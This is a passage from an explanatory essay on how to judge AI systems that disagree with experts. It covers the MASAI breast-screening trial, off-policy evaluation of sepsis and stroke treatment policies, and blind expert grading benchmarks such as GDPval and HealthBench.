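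The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and they narrowly did. They could not show that it reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. ecancer went further in its headline, crediting AI support with "fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers". The AI-supported group did have fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59. But a standard calculation from those counts gives a ratio of 0.73, with a confidence interval from about 0.49 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

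Interval cancers are so rare that even a very large trial leaves this much doubt. If the observed rates were the true ones, researchers would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Proving that a system is better than experts is slow and expensive when the outcomes are rare.

MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and could overrule the system, and Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial also removed the second reader from most mammograms and, at the same time, gave the remaining reader a risk score. It is strong evidence that the whole procedure can safely replace double reading, but it provides no separate figure for how often the AI was right when it disagreed with a radiologist.

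### Finding cancers that would have done no harm

A biopsy can confirm that a system was right about a cancer even though finding it did not help the patient. This happens in overdiagnosis, the detection of a disease that would otherwise never have come to light in the patient's lifetime. The patient then goes through unnecessary treatment. When a system disagrees with an expert, its answer can therefore be more correct and still lead to a worse result.

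MASAI illustrates how this can distort a measure of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects. Gommers and colleagues calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

AI-supported group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but a procedure can raise sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers. If the AI-supported group had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, and about two-thirds of the improvement would have remained.

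The two groups were alike at the start, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the group screened with AI and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may account for part of the excess. The rest were cancers that would have appeared after the two years or never, and a single screening round cannot show how many there were of each.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI-supported group later had 14 fewer invasive interval cancers. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. In situ interval cancers did not fall in the same way, with 7 in the AI-supported group and 4 in the other group. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* treats this as a reason to worry about overdiagnosis. But Hernström and colleagues found that about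 half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive, and that the number of lowest-grade cases had not increased.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more favourable view, arguing that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a harmless invasive cancer would often look the same at detection. The women's next screening rounds will be more informative. If AI support mostly led to earlier diagnoses, the control group should catch up, whereas an excess that lasts for many years would point to overdiagnosis.

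*Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* applies this test to a British trial that invited 189,386 men to a single blood test. Screening found prostate cancer in 1.19% of them. After 15 years, 7.08% of the invited men had a diagnosis, compared with 6.94% of the control group. The control group had nearly caught up, which suggests that most of the cancers found by screening would have been diagnosed anyway. The excess of 0.14 percentage points equals about one in eight of the cancers screening found. Its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.37 points, so the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly a third.

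Interval cancers are themselves a proxy, since the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths. They are a good proxy because they measure harm that screening failed to prevent, and a system cannot lower their number by labelling more harmless growths as cancer. But outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* point out that MASAI has not measured long-term outcomes.

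### The cost of waiting

A hurricane forecaster learns within a week how accurate a forecast was, but the MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening took almost five years to publish its main result. It enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, followed them for two years, and published the result in January 2026. By then, many Swedish regions had begun to introduce the technology, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial used version 1.7 of a commercial product, and developers had since released newer systems.

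An evaluator who can't wait another five years has to judge a new version by faster measures, and the Norwegian comparison of two versions of an AI model on old mammograms shows the risk. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. Radiologists had found all of these cancers, so the gain means that the new version agrees with them more often about cancers they catch. A system could surpass radiologists on interval cancers, which they did not catch, but the new version was no better than the old one on these (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). There may have been little room for improvement, since many interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier mammogram.

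## Estimating a treatment policy from records of what doctors did

Follow-up cannot show how a patient would have done on a drug the doctor did not give, but hospital records may include similar patients who received it. Off-policy evaluation uses such patients to estimate how well one treatment policy would do when the recorded decisions were made under another. In principle, it can credit a system for beneficial disagreements with doctors before anyone acts on the system's advice.

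Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common test case. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody knows for certain how much of each a given patient needs or when to start, and doctors vary widely in what they do. A system could therefore improve on doctors' decisions, and the records contain different treatments to compare.

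### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which are groups of similar measurements. It then chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

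The researchers set the reward at +100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died. They used intensive care records to estimate how likely each dose was to move a patient from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could try moves and lose games, the AI Clinician had to learn from treatments that doctors had already given.

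Komorowski and colleagues reported that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors'. They also found, in a separate set of patients, that mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's. No doctor had treated a patient on the system's advice, so both findings depend on how well past records can substitute for a trial.

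### How importance sampling works

The estimate of the AI Clinician's value came from importance sampling. This method gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose, and less weight to the others:

weight of a patient = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment / probability that doctors give it)

estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) / number of patients

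Suppose 1,000 similar patients each need one dosing decision. Doctors give 800 of them a low dose, and 560 survive (70%). They give the other 200 a high dose, and 160 survive (80%). Overall survival is 72%. A new policy would give everyone the high dose, so it agrees with the doctors on only 20% of patients. Importance sampling gives each high-dose patient a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 and each low-dose patient a weight of 0. Estimated survival under the new policy is 5 × 160 / 1,000 = 80%, which is higher than under the doctors' decisions despite the low agreement.

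That credit is deserved only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. If doctors kept the high dose for patients who looked stronger and didn't record that impression, the patients' strength may explain their better survival, and statistics alone cannot rule this out.

Long treatments create another problem because the weights multiply from step to step. A policy that always picks the same action in a given state gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero. The estimate then uses only patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends at every step. If doctors match the policy with probability 0.5 at each of 13 steps, they match it throughout for 0.5¹³ of patients, or 1 in 8,192. Among 3,855 patients, the expected number of full matches is about 0.5.

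If the records contain one such patient, who survived, the formula gives 8,192 × 100 / 3,855, or about 213, although the highest possible value is 100. If they contain no such patient, it gives zero, whatever the policy. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, but with a single matching patient, the estimate is just that patient's outcome.

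### 25 patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how serious this problem is. The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers. They used the same 25 actions and 750 states, with records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays. They learned a policy from 80% of the patients, tested it on the remaining 3,855, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

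On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for a mismatch. Gottesman and colleagues then tried the policy closest to the doctors' own practice, which always takes the action doctors most often chose in each state. Even this policy matched the full treatment of only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps.

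The team called these counts the effective sample size. Researchers more often calculate it from the weights:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

If nine of ten patients have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 11, the effective sample size is 20² / 130, or about 3. That one patient has more than half the total weight, so the ten provide about as much information as three equally weighted patients.

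A large effective sample size indicates that a policy is close to what doctors did, not that it is good. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a policy identical to the estimated doctors' policy has an effective sample size of all 500 patients by construction. The estimate for a policy that imitates the doctors is therefore precise and shows it to be as good as they are, while the estimate for a better policy that often departs from their choices is very uncertain.

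The learned policies also disagreed with doctors in partly arbitrary ways. Gottesman and colleagues ran the same learning method five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the procedure that sorted patients into 100 groups. The later policies recommended the same treatment as the original one only 26% of the time. At most one of two conflicting recommendations can be the best treatment, which means many of the treatments these policies chose over the doctors' cannot have been the best.

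### When never treating anyone looks best

Gottesman and colleagues compared the learned policy with the doctors' policy, a random policy and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Under one form of weighted importance sampling, never giving either treatment appeared to be the best policy. The estimate for this policy uses only patients who received neither treatment, and doctors leave patients untreated mostly because they are less ill.

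Another estimator put the learned policy ahead. It combined importance sampling with a model that predicts how patients respond to treatment, which makes the estimate less noisy but adds the model's errors, and these were large. The team's scale gives less weight to later rewards. On it, the doctors' policy scored about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50. Using the model alone gave the learned policy a score of about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

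The same oddity had appeared in the AI Clinician study. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of the study's 500 runs. The paper argued that importance sampling lets a policy avoid being penalized for hard cases. When doctors treat a very ill patient intensively and the patient dies, the death lowers the doctors' score. If the new policy recommends something else, that patient gets almost no weight in its score. With enough records, the score would instead reflect equally ill patients who received the recommended treatment, but there may be few or none.

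Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure, even though the policy's estimated value was high. This is weaker evidence against the original, because their version used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones and a different set of patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

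The developers made this objection in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients but denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score. Their system recommended less fluid than doctors gave but vasopressors for more patients, so it had not simply learned to leave people untreated. They had also restricted it to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

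The reply shows that the AI Clinician differs from a no-drug policy, but not that the AI Clinician's estimated value is reliable, since the same method had ranked an obviously bad policy above the doctors. The 5% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if doctors take a recommended action 5% of the time, they will take three in a row for only 1 patient in 8,000.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged the underlying limit, writing that "little inference can be drawn" where the doctors and the AI Clinician differ, whichever was right. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing on new patients. Later work supports their caution about these estimates. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, *Position* (2024) found that random policies sometimes outscored learned ones, depending on the measure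 and the reward.

### Plotting deaths against distance from the recommended dose

The AI Clinician's other main finding seems to avoid these complications. Mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the ones it recommended. To test for this, researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the one the policy recommended. If the curve is U-shaped with its lowest point at zero, patients did best when their doctors happened to give the recommended dose.

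Gottesman and colleagues drew these plots for their learned policy and got the expected U shape. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. For vasopressors, the three policies were indistinguishable. This measure therefore fails to separate a system that has learned something from one that departs from doctors' decisions arbitrarily.

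In the no-treatment plot, the distance from the recommended dose is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with that distance. The other plots look similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so all but the highest dose level are close to zero on the plot's scale. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, its plot is nearly the same as the no-treatment plot.

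In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the AI Clinician's developers acknowledged another weakness of their version. It averaged the dose difference over a patient's whole stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

Researchers still relate outcomes to disagreement with doctors, sometimes more carefully. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does this with regression and describes the results as associations, not effects of treatment. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients can remove some of the bias, but not bias from factors missing from the records.

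### A sepsis policy with three encouraging numbers

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, February 2026) compares two learning algorithms on MIMIC-III sepsis records. The existing one, IQL, learns only from actions in the records. The new one, Geo-IQL, adds a penalty for treatments unlike those doctors gave to similar patients. It measures the difference as the average distance to the ten most similar cases.

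| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors overall | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with doctors in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated gain over doctors | −0.0169 | +0.0138 |

Wanjari concludes that IQL mostly imitates doctors, whereas Geo-IQL departs from them strategically and improves on their decisions. But Geo-IQL's lower overall agreement shows only that it departs from doctors more often. A policy could have the same agreement rate whether its departures were improvements or arbitrary.

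The rise in agreement at the end of treatment is harder to interpret. Wanjari argues that a good policy should match the last treatments of both survivors and patients who died, because a survivor's last treatments probably helped the patient recover and a dying patient's were the doctors' response to a crisis. By this reasoning, a policy gets as much credit for matching doctors whose patient died as for matching doctors whose patient recovered. Doctors' last treatments may also be easier to match for some patients, since those about to leave intensive care probably need little treatment.

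*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (August 2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because they have moved a dying patient to comfort care. In the studies it cites, the share of intensive care deaths that followed the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. The records do not label these decisions, so a policy that learns from them may recommend stopping vasopressors for very ill patients whom doctors are still trying to save. High agreement with doctors' final decisions for each patient would then be a reason for concern.

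The estimated gain comes from the system's own predictions, so it isn't direct evidence of improvement. Geo-IQL learns a "Q-value" for each treatment, the total future reward it predicts if the patient gets that treatment. The gain is the average Q-value of the policy's choices minus that of the doctors' choices. Training steers the policy towards treatments with high Q-values, so the policy will tend to show a gain even if the Q-values are wrong. Geo-IQL's penalty also changes the rewards that its Q-values predict, which makes its gain hard to compare with IQL's. Wanjari gives no margin of error for any of the three sepsis figures.

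In a stronger test in the same paper, Wanjari trained both algorithms to control simulated robots and ran the resulting policies in the simulator. On a one-legged hopping robot, Geo-IQL scored 98.9 and IQL 80.1, although IQL's results varied widely between runs. These scores measure what the robot did under each policy, but there was no comparable way to find out what the recommended sepsis treatments would do.

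### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) examines how a policy can appear to beat doctors even when the evaluator does not rely on the policy's own Q-values. The study drew on a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. In its main analysis, which used the 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018, policies chose among six combinations of drugs, mostly drugs that prevent blood clots. There were only two decisions per patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge.

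Even with only two decisions, importance sampling was unusable. Doctors had prescribed one combination to 59% of patients and another to 1.7%, so a few patients with rare treatments received very large weights. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients.

Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which evaluates a fixed policy with separately trained models. The method works backwards from the outcome, first training a model to predict it from the patient's condition and the discharge prescription. It uses that model to predict the outcome under the prescription the new policy would choose, then trains a model to predict that result from the patient's condition and treatment at the earlier decision. This uses every patient's data, but for rare treatments it relies on predictions learned from few examples.

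In about 450 training runs, estimates from the policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The exact ratios may not hold for sepsis, but a gap this large is a good reason not to accept Geo-IQL's gain without further checks.

Fitted Q-evaluation also produced an apparent gain, with the learned policy's estimated reward 0.0101 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.0002). The reward depended mainly on patients' disability after three months, on a scale from 0 to 6, with a penalty if their condition worsened soon after the stroke. One point of disability changes the reward by about 0.167, so the gain was equivalent to only about 0.06 points, but a reader could easily have taken it as proof that the policy was better.

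Rhee suspected that the reward partly measured how ill patients were at the start. To correct for this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information other than treatment, and scored patients by how much better or worse they did than predicted. A patient expected to reach 4 on the scale who ended at 3 now counted as a success. After a similar correction to the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291, confidence interval −0.002 to +0.007).

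Subtracting a number that does not depend on treatment should lower the value of every policy equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Since the difference shrank by three-quarters, the original estimate probably reflected something other than the effect of treatment. The comparison is imperfect, because the corrected reward also dropped separate terms for death and for nearly full recovery. Correcting only the three-month outcome turned the estimate negative, at −0.0065, which suggests that small choices about the reward can change the estimate by more than the supposed gain.

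A standard check, the E-value, had not detected the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The original gain had an E-value of 18.37, which looks very robust. But the illness that distorted the reward was in the records, so the E-value did not test for it.

Other analyses supported the correction. When the outcome was disability after one year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. A direct comparison of treatments found no significant reduction in repeat strokes. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee estimates a gain of only about 0.0045 even after allowing for this. The result applies to hospitals that already followed guidelines closely, so a learned policy might still improve stroke treatment elsewhere.

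### Staying close to what doctors already do

One response to these problems is to evaluate only policies that resemble existing practice. Gottesman and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". They recommend limiting policies to treatments that doctors gave often enough to assess, and letting a policy spread its recommendations over several treatments instead of always picking one.

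Suppose a policy copies the doctors' mix of treatments at 12 of 13 steps and always picks one treatment at the remaining step. If doctors gave that treatment half the time, half the patients have a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of 0. About 1,900 of the 3,855 patients then count toward the estimate, instead of half a patient. An evaluator could learn a good deal from them, provided the records include the reasons for the doctors' choice.

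Importance sampling can therefore show that a policy improves on usual care when the policy makes only a few changes and some doctors already make them. Gottesman and colleagues describe this as helping clinicians copy "the best doctors at their best moments", which would be a real advance on average care. But the method can't evaluate a policy whose advantage comes from treatments that hardly any doctor has tried.

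### Asking doctors about treatments they did not give

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose filling gaps in the records with expert estimates. A doctor looks at a recorded case and estimates how the patient would have done on another treatment. The evaluator then combines these estimates with the recorded outcomes.

Counting each annotation as a new patient would give the wrong answer. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. One kind always recovers and the other never does, whatever the treatment, so every policy has a recovery rate of one half. The records contain one patient of each kind, and a doctor correctly annotates that the patient who recovered would also have recovered on the other treatment. Counting this annotation as a third patient would raise the estimated recovery rate to two-thirds.

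Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations, so a patient still counts once. The estimate for a single decision is unbiased if the annotations are correct on average and cover every treatment that the policy might choose but that is missing from the records. The method outperformed ordinary importance sampling on toy problems and a simulator inspired by healthcare, even with imperfect annotations.

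But the annotations bring expert opinion back into the score. For a treatment no doctor has given, the estimate rests entirely on what doctors think would have happened. If they wrongly believe that an early vasopressor would harm a certain kind of patient, a policy that correctly recommends it will get a low score for that recommendation. Annotations are more useful when doctors understand a treatment's effects well but seldom have a reason to use it.

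### Reporting a range instead of one number

Another approach is to state what the records can't settle. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated patient population that researchers built from MIMIC-III to compare policies. The simulation has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. For 87% of the state-treatment combinations, doctors had given the treatment 20 times or fewer, so the simulation needs a rule for what happens to the patient next.

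By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that a rarely recorded treatment works like the average of the well-recorded ones for the same state. Its software also has a harsher rule, under which any such treatment kills the patient. Alif and colleagues calculated the survival rate under each rule, and the highest rate the records would allow if these treatments worked as well as possible.

| Policy | Rare treatments are fatal | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments are as good as possible |
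|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random choice | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Choosing treatments at random appears almost as good as the doctors' policy under the default rule, but nearly all the simulated patients die under the harsh rule. The estimates for the doctors' policy also differ widely between the two rules, because about 48% of its simulated patients receive a rarely recorded treatment at least once.

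Alif and colleagues propose ranking one policy above another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. When at least one of the two policies uses rare treatments, only 6.6% of comparisons meet this condition. No policy is certain to beat either the doctors or random choice.

The share rises to 46.3% under an added assumption of "no hidden benefit", meaning that rare treatments are no better than the average of the well-recorded ones. This is often reasonable, since doctors may avoid a treatment because it is harmful. But the assumption makes the rankings clearer by ruling out one of the main ways a policy could surpass doctors, which is to find a rarely used treatment that works better.

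Even these ranges can be too optimistic. When researchers knew exactly how a sepsis simulator worked, none of 152,237 rankings was wrong, but about one in ten was wrong when they had to estimate the effects of the well-recorded treatments from simulated hospital records, as a real evaluator would.

### Testing a policy on new patients

Only a prospective trial can show what happens when doctors follow recommendations they would not have followed before. The published evidence for the AI Clinician and Geo-IQL is retrospective, and papers from late 2026 still estimate the value of sepsis policies from old records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, applied weighted importance sampling to the records of 6,928 patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

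One of the better candidates for a trial is a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock patients already receiving norepinephrine. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned the rule from records of 3,608 patients in California and tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have been started on vasopressin, but doctors started it in only 31%. The adjusted odds of dying were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

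This is more persuasive than the original sepsis results because the question is narrower, the hospitals are more varied, and Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients that changed over time. But the data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could affect both treatment and survival. Also, more than half of all patients did not receive vasopressin but would have under the rule, and they may have differed from the patients who did receive it in ways that nobody recorded.

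A trial could settle the question, and it could be smaller than one for breast screening because death from septic shock is common. About 40% of the patients in the test records died in hospital. If following the rule really reduced the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 35%. A trial with roughly 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trial would need more patients if doctors in the comparison group often made the same decisions as the rule, or if doctors assigned to follow the rule often ignored it.

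Researchers could reduce this dilution by enrolling only patients for whom the rule and the doctor disagree, and randomly assigning each to one of the two recommendations. Patients assigned to the rule's recommendation would then do better than the others if the rule improves on doctors' decisions, and worse if it departs from them arbitrarily. But doctors could ethically enrol a patient only if they considered both treatments acceptable, so the trial would exclude the cases where they were most sure the rule was wrong.

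## Asking experts to judge the disagreement instead of supplying the answer

Many disagreements concern a diagnosis, a report or a plan that an expert can inspect, so an evaluator does not have to wait for an outcome. Experts can compare two unlabelled answers to the same case, one from the system and one from another expert, or grade a single answer against a list of criteria. Neither method requires the system to reproduce an answer that an expert wrote in advance.

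Experts judging a disagreement can credit an answer they would never have thought of, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A radiologist may overlook a hairline fracture but see it at once when somebody marks it on the scan. Fan Hui came to prefer the reply AlphaGo had predicted over the one he had played. But experts mark down a better answer when it looks wrong to them. One commentator thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, and a panel of professionals voting on the spot might have thought so too.

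The three imagined systems show how much the result depends on the judges. Suppose again that the expert is right on 90% of cases, and that when the expert is right and the system disagrees, the judges side with the expert 90% of the time. The table gives the number of cases per 1,000 in which the judges prefer the system, minus the number in which they prefer the expert.

| System | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Judges recognise 80% of the system's corrections | Judges recognise 20% of them |
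|---|---|---|---|
| Improver | 116 | +19 | −77 |
| Imitator | 28 | −8 | −20 |
| Arbitrary deviator | 116 | −77 | −90 |

Good judges rank the systems correctly, with only the improver beating the expert. Judges who miss most of the corrections rank the imitator first, as an agreement score does. The improver wins a majority of its disagreements only if judges recognise at least 68% of its corrections. Judges trained the same way as the expert may fall well short of that on habitual mistakes, such as a faint shadow that all radiologists dismiss, unless somebody explains why the other answer is better. Debate is meant to provide that explanation.

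### Why only the disagreements count

Suppose a system and an expert each answer the same 1,000 cases and agree on 900. Whether those 900 answers are right or wrong, they count equally toward both scores, so they can't affect which of the two is more accurate. Shared errors therefore don't affect this comparison, though they badly distort agreement scores. Judges need to review only the other 100 cases, which saves a great deal of expert time.

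Say they prefer the system in 65 and the expert in 35. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

statistic = (65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 30² / 100 = 9

Coin tosses would produce a statistic of 9 or more only about 3 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.003), so luck is an unlikely explanation. The system's lead is 30 cases out of 1,000, or three percentage points. The same lead would be much weaker evidence if the system had disagreed with the expert more often. With 500 disagreements split 265 to 235, the statistic would be 1.8 and p about 0.18.

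In the study of virtual urgent care by Zeltzer and colleagues, graders preferred the AI system in about 96 visits and the doctor in about 52, and rated the rest equal. McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 13 and a p of about 0.0003. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the grading was not blind, and a bias in the system's favour would produce an equally small p.

### Planting random departures

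An evaluator can check the judges by mixing made-up disagreements in with the real ones. To make one, the evaluator takes a case where the system and the expert agreed and replaces the system's answer with a different one chosen at random. Good judges should nearly always prefer the expert's answer to the replacement.

Suppose, as an illustration, that judges prefer 65% of the system's departures and 20% of the planted ones. If the system's bad departures fool them as often as the planted ones do, at least this share of its departures must be real improvements:

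(0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.56

If the judges preferred half of the planted departures, the minimum would fall to 0.30. If they preferred 65%, the system would have done no better than the arbitrary deviator, no matter how small the p-value was.

The calculation works only if the planted answers are as convincing as the system's own mistakes. A random diagnosis from a list of hundreds would often be absurd, and judges would reject it even if they couldn't spot a subtle error. A better choice would be a wrong answer that a competent doctor might give, written in the system's style.

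Evaluators can also plant corrections, using cases where a biopsy has shown that the expert was wrong and the other answer was right. Suppose judges prefer only 40% of these corrections and 10% of the planted errors. If a system is right in two-thirds of its disagreements with the expert, judges would then prefer its answer in only 30% of them. Without the planted corrections, an evaluator would probably conclude that the system was worse than the expert.

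*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a related experiment with 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom correctly disagreed with deliberately wrong AI advice on a skin problem. Those doctors knew that the advice came from an AI and had no competing answer to compare it with, so judges in a blind comparison might do better. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how often judges accept a wrong answer instead of assuming that they rarely do.

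### Blind comparison with professionals' work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large published example of blind comparison. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

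For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked the products without being told who or what had made them. A single comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, making nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the October 2025 paper, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. Current models are much stronger, but a score above 50% would still not show that a model had overtaken the professionals, because ties count as successes. If a fifth of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, a model would score 60% while being only as good as the professionals. To show that it is better, a model has to win more often than it loses, as in McNemar's test.

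Two graders of the same product agreed 70.8% of the time, if a tie against a win or loss counts as half an agreement. If ties are ignored and graders err independently, each grader picked the better product about 82% of the time. Averages over thousands of comparisons can be informative at that accuracy, but one grader's verdict on one task is weak evidence. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. So judging becomes less reliable as systems approach expert level, when evaluators need it most.

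Graders may also agree because they share a taste for good presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, yet Claude had the higher overall score. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and layouts more carefully raised its win rate by five points. Clients care about layout, so it is fair to consider it when judging a finished product, but doing so is a problem if the evaluator wants to know whose analysis is right.

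Expert graders are expensive, so evaluators are tempted to use AI judges instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three to compare responses to GDPval tasks, hiding who or what produced each response and balancing the positions in which responses appeared. The AI judges agreed with one another in 72 to 77% of comparisons, about as often as the human graders did, though AI judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

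### Grading against doctors' criteria

A list of criteria lets an evaluator grade an answer without comparing it with another answer. In OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors wrote criteria for medical conversations, such as whether a response should refer the patient to emergency care, and a grader decides whether each response meets them. An answer that no doctor would have written can still earn full marks. However, the criteria are still a reference standard, so a correct insight that no criterion covers earns no marks, and a system loses marks for correctly departing from a mistaken criterion.

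Doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all judgments were "met", two doctors judging at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is only about 0.37. On HealthBench's own measure, agreement between doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, about the same as between doctors and an AI grader.

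Little of this disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others, since the doctor's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Evaluators could reduce some of the disagreement by writing fuller cases, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation.

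A newer version, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases based on doctors' conversations with AI. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also collected answers from doctors in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and access to the web. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 out of 100 for these doctors, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, and 59 for a version of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. By May 2026 another system, MDIA, had reached 62.7.

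The doctors' low score leaves room above expert level, so this measure can show whether a system surpasses them. The choice of cases should also have made the test harder for the models. In about a third of the cases, doctors had deliberately looked for models' weaknesses, and *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

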